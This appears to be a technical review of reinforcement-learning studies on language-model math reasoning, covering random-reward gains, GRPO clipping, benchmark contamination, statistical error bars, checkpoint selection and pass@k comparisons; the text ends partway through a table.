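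Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network by changing the activity of selected neurons and copying activity from one run of the model into another. According to Mao and colleagues, the study found that middle layers retrieve a memorised answer and later layers adapt to it. Gains were smaller on LiveMathBench, another mathematics test, and Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute them to better formatting or to ability that the model had not been using, rather than to memorisation.

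### What GRPO does with random rewards

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. The 2026 version by Shao and colleagues emphasises clipping in its abstract. Clipping is a rule that limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical limit of 20%, a batch stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth, or down once it has fallen by a fifth.

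Clipping stops rewards and penalties from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is above 1, so rewards can always push it up, but penalties stop pushing it down at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, so neither direction has much of an advantage. When rewards are decided by coin flip, rewards and penalties are equally common, so on balance clipping favours tokens that were already likely.

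Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps without it. However, results without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs reached high scores, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms using random rewards. No change to the model can raise its expected reward in this setting, so an algorithm that estimates the direction of improvement without bias should leave accuracy unchanged on average. RLoo and REBEL, which are designed to follow that direction, kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy steady. GRPO could change it considerably, as could PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

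Oertell and colleagues then tried a problem without language, a two-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options and learns from the rewards. Both options gave the same average reward. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm without clipping, did not drift towards either option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever one was more likely to be chosen at the start.

The bandit problem involves no pretraining, so contamination can't have caused the bias there. But the bandit can show only why RL strengthens existing habits, not why those habits lead to correct answers on MATH-500. If the habit is to reproduce a memorized solution, GRPO and contamination would produce the gain together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

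Other results suggest that clipping plays a smaller part. According to *Checking the Checkers*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias is too small to guide learning and that random rewards help some non-Qwen models too. In Mao and colleagues' main experiments, only about 0.24% of 434,000 training steps had any token outside the clipping limits. No token went outside them in an earlier set of 55 runs, yet some of those runs still improved. Updates from random rewards cancel out only on average, so a single run can produce a better or worse model by chance.

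### How well the model fits the task

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers the strength of the starting model as an alternative explanation. If a model is right 80% of the time, rewards assigned by a fair coin flip go to wrong answers in 10% of its attempts. If it is right 20% of the time, they go to wrong answers in 40% of its attempts, and random rewards do more damage.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more broadly whether surprising claims about RL depend on how well the model already fits the task, which they measure by its pass@k on that task. The claims included that one training example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate. Many of these results appeared only when the fit was already strong, while standard RL also worked on harder tasks. Pass@k therefore helps predict when a surprising result will carry over to another model, but it can't rule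 out contamination, because memorized answers also raise it.

The habit of writing Python is a more concrete example of what a good fit might be. Shao and colleagues found that 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain, averaged over the rewards they analysed, came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code. When they rewarded boxed answers only if the output contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But when they added a similar condition to the reward for wrong answers, the gain on MATH-500 remained, so code can't explain all of the improvement. They mention less repetition as another habit that RL may strengthen.

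The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. It wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and was less accurate with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Almost all of its gain with RL came from problems where it stopped using code. Here too, RL could have raised the score mainly by changing how often the model used methods it already had. Shao and colleagues sensibly recommend testing new RL methods on several model families and comparing them with random and format rewards.

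### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues provide the most direct challenge to contamination as a full explanation. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, used 800 for training and kept 200 for testing. They took 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, and trained copies of each for 500 steps. Four copies received correct rewards and eight received coin flips. Three of the checkpoints show the pattern:

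| Checkpoint | Accuracy before RL (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Early mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |

Random rewards thus became much more effective after only 5 billion tokens of mid-training. But the gain came from four of the eight runs at that checkpoint, which ended at 59.0% to 77.5% accuracy. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Later checkpoints were no more dependable. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints had a mean gain above 10 points. Of the 96 random-reward runs from these checkpoints, 15 ended with at least 50% accuracy, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints.

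The later checkpoint might have improved more only because the random rewards were reinforcing better answers. To separate the effect of the answers from that of the checkpoint, Mao and colleagues saved answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

| Source of the outputs | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
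|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the quality of the outputs can't be the only cause. The means and the best runs differ greatly, though. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 averaged a gain of about 0.4. A paper that reported only the best run would make a rare result look like the normal effect of random rewards.

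These gains are much more likely to come from familiarity with this kind of problem than from memorized answers, since the problems themselves were new. OLMo-2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training set and other problems in the same style, and the model began to improve under random rewards just after it started training on them. The mid-training mixture changed in other ways too, so the timing doesn't prove that these problems were responsible.

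Some of the improvement may also come from how the model presents its answers. Fifteen runs reached 50% under lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, none did, and 11 of the 15 scored exactly 0%. A similar problem could lower scores before RL. One OLMo-3 checkpoint often answered a question and then wrote another, so the extractor could take a number from the second question instead. Cutting off its outputs before the second question raised its score from 15.5% to 53% without any training. If RL with random rewards happened to teach the model to stop after its answer, the higher score would look like a large gain in arithmetic.

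Training can also raise scores without real questions. Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The model initially scored 20.5% on real test problems. After training, one of 32 runs reached 68.5%, but the average fell to 17.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ended above 23%. The training data contained no problems to solve, so the successful runs seem to have improved by changing how the model responds to the instruction.

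### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

A simple check for contamination is to compare a model's results on an old test with its results on a similar test written after its training data ended. On AIME 2024, rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. The AIME 2025 questions were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model Shao and colleagues used. On that test, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the effects of the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

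The same check can be revealing for models trained with correct rewards. LIMR is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose developers applied RL on a small set of selected problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both models in their common harness:

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Difference | +10.0 | −0.9 |

LIMR scored 10 points higher than its base model on the 2024 test, an improvement of about 50%, but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 test. We would expect this pattern if RL had mainly made stored answers easier to produce. But each test has only 30 problems, so the gain is worth three problems and the loss about a quarter of one, and chance could have a large effect on the scores. The 2025 test also seems to have been harder for the base model, and a method that helps with moderately difficult problems might add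 little on very hard ones. I would treat the lack of a gain in 2025 as a reason to test LIMR on more new problems, rather than as proof of contamination.

A new test also doesn't stay new for long. AIME 2025 was too recent to be in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but the data for a model pretrained in 2026 could easily include its questions and solutions. The RL training problems also need to be checked for overlap with the test, since developers often collect them from the same competitions.

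### RL on the test questions themselves

Another check is to train one copy of a model on the benchmark's training set and another on its test set. If seeing the test questions during RL gives a large advantage, the second copy should score much higher. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Accuracy on the test set (%) | Before RL | RL on training set | RL on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
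| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaleR problems | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 |

The two copies scored almost the same. On MATH, RL with only a tenth of the training set reached 73.64%. The gap was much larger with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A copy fine-tuned on worked solutions to the MATH training problems scored 42.00%, compared with 64.20% for one fine-tuned on the test questions and their answers. This suggests that a model stores much less about individual questions during a short RL run than during SFT, perhaps because the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

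Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions out of RL training is no longer enough to show that a model generalises. That is reasonable, but their check can't detect questions that the model saw in pretraining. If Qwen had already memorised both the training set and the test set, RL on either could make it better at recalling both, and the two scores would still match. They say they ruled out leakage because both RL-tuned copies beat the starting model, but the coin-flip experiments show that a contaminated model's score can also rise a long way after RL. Chen et al.'s similar results with Llama-3-8B are more reassuring, because a closely related Llama model could complete little of MATH-500 from memory.

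## Is the difference larger than the noise?

LIMR's ten-point lead over its base model on AIME 2024 was worth three problems. A different set of 30 problems could easily have changed that lead, and so could a fresh sample of answers, another computer or a second training run. Each of these four sources of chance variation has its own remedy:

| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Which questions are in the test | More questions, and comparing the models question by question |
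| Which answers the model happens to write | Several answers to each question |
| Which hardware and software ran | The same machine and software for both models |
| Which training run the developers kept | Repeating the training |

Drawing more answers is usually the easiest of these, but it can't replace the others. A thousand answers to each of 30 questions would measure a model's accuracy on those 30 very precisely, but the result could still be far from its accuracy on similar questions. That wouldn't matter for a claim about MATH-500 alone. But most claims are about mathematical ability, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool.

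### The standard error of an accuracy

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if someone drew the test again. For a model that answers each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points with 30 questions and 2.0 with 500. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 14% to 46% on the small test and from 26% to 34% on the large one.

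This formula combines variation from the questions with variation from the answers. To separate them, let V be the variance in difficulty between questions, W the average variance between answers to the same question, and K the number of answers per question. Then

SE = √((V + W/K)/n).

Miller works through an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions (V) is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same question (W) is 1/6. With 30 questions, the standard error falls from 9.1 percentage points with one answer per question to 5.8 with ten, but it cannot fall below 5.3 however many answers are sampled.

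Greedy decoding removes the variation between answers to the same question, but it can increase the variation between questions. If the questions in Miller's example are true-or-false, a model using greedy decoding always gets a question right if its chance of doing so was above 50%, and otherwise always gets it wrong. V then rises to 1/4, and the standard error returns to 9.1 points. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

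Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, many questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error in Miller's data.

The usual interval is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 100-question tests with known true accuracies and found that the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a base model gets 0 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never solve such a problem. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to about 11% in this case.

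### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose a base model answers 320 of 500 questions correctly (64%) and its RL-tuned version answers 350 (70%). If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the 6-point gain is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 3.0 points. But both models answered the same questions, and an easy question is probably easy for both. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If RL fixes f questions and breaks b, this is approximately

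SE = √(((f + b)/n − ((f − b)/n)²)/n).

If RL fixed 60 questions and broke 30, the standard error is √((0.18 − 0.0036)/500), or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain is 2.3 to 9.7 points, whereas ignoring the pairing gives 0.2 to 11.8. If RL had fixed 32 and broken 2, the gain would still be 6 points, but the standard error would be only 1.1. Readers can't calculate the standard error from the two accuracies alone, so researchers need to publish the results for each question or at least the correlation between the models' scores.

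Some of the 90 changed answers may not be due to RL, since a base model sampled twice would also get different questions right each time. Averaging scores over several answers per question reduces this noise. Without averaging, two models that disagree this often would need to answer more than 1,500 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

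Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable. Suppose the RL-tuned model solves three AIME problems that the base model misses, and misses none that the base model solves. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. The standard paired interval is too narrow for small tests, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the models.

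### Running the same test again

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores move when only the evaluation's random seed changes, running nine models 20 times each on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems), and on MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on the two small sets. The upper figure is probably the distance between the lowest and highest runs, because the standard deviation from sampling 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points. Even that is enough for a single run to create or hide a typical gain, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size.

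They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, one Open-RS model's score varied by up to 8 points, and the score of the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by up to 6. Averages of ten runs would probably differ by 4 or 5 points by chance even if the five clusters were identical, so hardware may account for only part of the variation.

Even greedy decoding can produce different outputs on different machines. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in how a processor rounds can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then diverges. *AgriManager* (2026), a study of RL for farm management, tested one checkpoint on two machines with the same type of GPU but different drivers, and 6 of 128 simulated episodes came out differently. Copying the base model's score from another paper therefore adds a source of error that testing both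 models on one machine would largely avoid.

### RL on a distilled model

As mentioned earlier, Hochlehnert and colleagues found smaller gains when RL started from a distilled model, and small gains are harder to tell from noise. The table gives their results for the 1.5B distilled model and four of the models trained from it with RL. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, with ten runs for AIME and three for the other tests:

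| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

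They concluded that most of the RL-tuned models were not meaningfully better than the distilled model, and that only DeepScaleR had robust, significant gains across benchmarks. Two of the other models, the L1 pair, are little evidence against RL because their developers trained them mainly to write shorter answers.

One of their charts supports this conclusion by showing that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the spread of the distilled model's individual runs. This test is too strict because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. Using ten-run averages, DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, and STILL-3's gain of 6.0 has one of 2.3, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain either gain. But these standard errors don't account for the choice of problems, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so doubts about STILL-3 are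 still reasonable.

The distinction between DeepScaleR's gain and FastCuRL's is less convincing. FastCuRL scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and its main shortfall was 3.3 points on AIME 2025, or about one problem. If DeepScaleR's gain is real, FastCuRL's probably is too.

STILL-3 also shows how much one checkpoint's score can vary between evaluations. Its developers reported 39.3% on AIME 2024, 4.6 points above Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. Tu and colleagues found a 7.9-point gap between the reported score and their own rerun, though they warn that such gaps can partly reflect differences in decoding and in how samples are averaged.

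### One checkpoint or a training method?

Testing a checkpoint many times gives a better estimate of its accuracy, but that checkpoint is still only one example of what the training method produces. A second RL run would use a different question order and sample different answers, so it would reward different outputs. The standard error of a checkpoint's score doesn't include this variation between runs. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of RL for agents that use a computer terminal, explicitly states that its standard deviations cover repeated evaluations of one fixed checkpoint.

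When researchers do repeat RL training, the runs usually score within a few points of each other. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, although their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3B model five times to answer questions with a search tool. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but on a test with 125 questions, the standard deviations for the methods it compared reached 2.2 to 2.8 points. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used RL on programming problems, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models and about half a point or less for 32B models. The spread can be wider, as in *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), where three GRPO runs from one starting model had a standard deviation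 of 1.5 points on the overall average and 2.8 on one benchmark.

These figures include some evaluation noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested one RL checkpoint twice, along with two near-copies of its training run, and attributed most of the variation in individual benchmark scores to evaluation rather than training.

RL on the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, far more than this spread. Gains of one or two points on a distilled model could easily disappear in another run, and so could many reported advantages of one RL method over another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. The variant led on AIME by a point of pass@1 in the main run but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points in the two repeats. With 256 tries per problem, it led in all three runs.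 Larger differences can hold up across runs. In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025), adding a new method to GRPO raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 45.2% over five seeds, with standard deviations below one point.

Separate RL runs can also produce models that behave differently. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depend on its reasoning after each of three RL runs that rewarded accuracy. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant by itself, so a researcher with only the second checkpoint could have reported the opposite of what the other two showed. The runs with random rewards described in the previous section varied much more.

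The main reason for single runs is the compute that training requires. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for each experimental run and 100,000 for its largest, so repeating everything would have been hard to justify. There is less reason to rely on single runs in smaller studies. The 90 runs behind *AgriManager*'s main tables took 1,054 GPU-hours in total, about 12 each.

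Three runs, the usual number, give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run three times and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Three runs can show that a result is fragile, but agreement among them is weak evidence that a fourth would match.

### Choosing the best result

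RL runs save many checkpoints, and their scores go up and down. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and a single run of AIME measures each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer reports the best of the 20 scores, it will on average be about 9 points too high because of luck.

Papers often defend picking the best RL checkpoint on the test questions by applying the same rule to every RL method they compare. *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, for example, checks every model every five steps and reports the checkpoint with the highest overall score. That may be fair between RL methods, but a base model has only one checkpoint, so its score gets no such boost. The rule therefore inflates the gain over the base model, even if it leaves the ranking of RL methods unchanged.

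*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured the effect of checkpoint selection by rescoring its RL runs under different rules. Picking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with stopping every run at the same point. The main results held, but several leads of less than a point reversed.

Picking a checkpoint by its score is a sensible way to choose a product, provided that someone then measures its accuracy on other tasks. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes using a test of 19 tasks to find the best checkpoints in RL runs and shipping the top scorers. *Credit Where It Matters* chose checkpoints on validation tasks and saved the benchmark for the final evaluation.

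Choosing a checkpoint and scoring it on the same questions doesn't always distort the score much. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose checkpoints on one half of its test prompts and scored them on the other half, over 200 random splits. The scores were within 0.3 percentage points of those on the full set. But *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reusing the selection questions for scoring can overstate the gain, and it could not establish that the selected checkpoints were better than the last one.

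Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If RL changes nothing and each of six independent benchmarks has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. If a paper features only that benchmark, readers can't tell that this happened. Hochlehnert and colleagues list results for all six of their benchmarks, so readers can see that DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.5 on Minerva.

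## Does RL add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A higher score after RL can mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally, or that it solves problems it had never solved before. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by having each model try every question many times.

### Pass@k and coverage

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its questions.

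Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n answers to each question and count the c correct ones. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. *QuestA* (2025), a study of RL with modified questions, also rejects that formula for its high variance. The usual estimator comes from OpenAI's 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

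C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The estimator therefore gives the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. If one of ten answers is correct, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, compared with 41% from the simpler formula.

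When k equals n, there is only one group of answers, so each question counts as solved or unsolved. The result is coverage, the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in n tries. Coverage is noisy for hard questions. A question that a model solves once in 1,024 tries on average has a 63% chance of counting as solved in 1,024 tries. To reduce this noise, *QuestA* draws at least twice as many answers as the largest k.

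Pass@k and ordinary accuracy can rank two models differently. Suppose a base model solves each of 80 questions out of 100 with probability 0.2 per try and never solves the other 20. After RL, it solves each of 60 questions with probability 0.9 per try and never solves the other 40.

| Tries per question (k) | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 47.2 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
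| 7 | 63.2 | 60.0 |
| 64 | 80.0 | 60.0 |

The RL-tuned model is far ahead with one try, but the base model overtakes it after six. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on any single question, the model with the higher chance of success per try is ahead for any number of tries. The curves can cross only because they average over questions. Here, RL made 60 questions much easier and 20 impossible.

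### The base models that caught up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such crossings in released models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with RL-tuned versions from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Oat-Zero and DAPO. Both models in each pair had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Each model had 128 tries per question on most of the six mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

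The RL-tuned models were ahead with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead but lost their leads as the number of tries grew.

Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems each 7B model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that the *SimpleRL-Zoo* model solved. By chance, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight, so this list is much weaker evidence than the pattern across many models and benchmarks.

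Yue and colleagues tested whether the RL-tuned model's solutions were new by measuring the perplexity of those solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The RL-tuned model's solutions had about the same perplexities as the base model's more probable solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good solution paths more likely but adds no new ones, so the base model sets a limit on the RL-tuned one. The perplexity test covered only two problems, which is very little support for a claim about all reasoning paths.

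In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
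| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered coverage by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered coverage by another 4.4. Stopping after 150 steps would have kept most of the accuracy gain with little loss of coverage.

These figures don't fit the paper's statement that base models consistently overtake RL-tuned ones. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in this setup. At 256 tries on MATH-500, all six RL-tuned models scored higher than the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six scored higher, also by tiny margins. Most of these differences are probably noise. The results better fit a weaker claim, that RL greatly raises accuracy while coverage stays about the same or falls.

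Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, offer a reason for the crossings. They sampled 256 solutions to each competition problem and grouped those with similar wording. RL greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, which helps accuracy, but also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions increased the number of distinct correct solutions. This matches Yue and colleagues' finding that the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested.

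### Could the base model be guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and in 128 tries about 12% of the time. Guessing probably favors base models, because their answers vary more and so cover more of the possible numbers.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading each model's correct answers to questions it solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, there were 25 of these questions for each model, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the RL-tuned model's. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any working. They could then judge six hard problems for each model, and found sound solutions for five of the base model's and four of the RL-tuned model's.

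One solution in the paper, given as an example of the base model's correct reasoning, contains two arithmetic errors. The problem says how many people in a town own each of four items, among other figures, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the model reaches the right answer, 73. On the way, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The errors cancel out when it subtracts one total from the other. The method is right, so this isn't a random guess, but a strict marker would reject the working.

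In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, a metric that requires a correct chain of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) as well as a correct answer. They conclude that RL promotes correct reasoning even though its reward depends only on the answer. The stricter requirement can lower scores a lot. Suppose a base model gets the right answer in 2% of its tries, but only a tenth of those have valid working. In 128 tries, it has a 92% chance of at least one right answer but a 23% chance of at least one with valid working. The weak point of such a metric is that people or models have to judge the working, including whether it counts as valid when its errors cancel out.

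Programming problems avoid most of this difficulty, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on these problems. One of their tests used 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, so memorised solutions are also less likely than on MATH-500. The starting models for code were instruction-tuned or distilled, not pure base models, but the results still make it unlikely that lucky guesses explain all the crossings.

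### Prompts, temperatures and budgets

Yue and colleagues gave the base models the prompts from RL training and no solved examples, which lowered their scores at k = 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH-500 in this setup, compared with 64.6% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' harness. The prompts therefore exaggerate how far the base models trailed the RL-tuned ones with one try. They can't explain why the base models overtook them with many tries, since a poor prompt should lower those scores too.

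Temperature is harder to choose. A higher temperature can help when only one of many answers has to be right, but it also causes more mistakes. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0 and that the RL-tuned model changed little. They then raised the RL-tuned model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied, token by token, as the base model's at 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9. The RL-tuned model did slightly better but still trailed the base model, so its lower variety at 0.6 explains only part of the gap.

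Zhang and colleagues tested their RL-tuned Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, varying only the temperature. Its pass@256 was 58.25% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. A difference of two or three points between a base model and an RL-tuned one could therefore disappear at another temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the combination described earlier, in which the RL-tuned model chooses the token only where the two models differ on the most likely token. It reached 67.50% at 256 tries, 6.1 points above the RL-tuned model's best result. Much of the loss of coverage from RL may therefore come from needlessly reduced variety where the two models agree on the most likely token.

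Both models need the same number of tries, and that number must be large enough to support the claim. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct path exists anywhere in a model's output distribution, but stops at k = 8 to save computation. Eight tries reveal almost nothing about rare solutions, because a model that solves a question in 1% of its tries has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight.

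Models given the same number of tries can also use different amounts of computation. If the RL-tuned model in the table of 100 questions wrote answers eight times as long, the base model could make eight tries with the computation the RL-tuned model uses for one. The base model would then solve about 67 questions at least once, while the RL-tuned model would solve 54. The extra tries only help someone who can tell which of the eight answers is right. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one of eight answers from Llama-3.1-8B was correct for 44.7% of GSM8K questions. The most common of the eight answers was correct for only 18.7%, and the model's ordinary single answer for 13.3%.

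Finally, a crossing can be noise, because both curves come from a limited set of questions. *When Pass@$k$ Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares the models question by question and puts joint confidence bands around the whole difference between the curves, so that looking at many values of k doesn't make a false crossing more likely. It interprets real crossings much as in the 100-question example, as a sign that RL moves probability of success from some questions to others, not as evidence of a fixed ceiling on what a base model could learn.

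### Following each question through RL

Averages can't show whether an RL-tuned model's new correct answers are ones that the base model could also find. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the result for every question before and after RL. They compared the deployed score, which uses the one answer that the model gives by default, with coverage over 200 tries. They used the same 300 questions, temperature and answer format for both models in a pair. On DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems, the results were:

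| Accuracy (%) | Deployed, before RL | Deployed, after RL | Coverage, before RL | Coverage, after RL |
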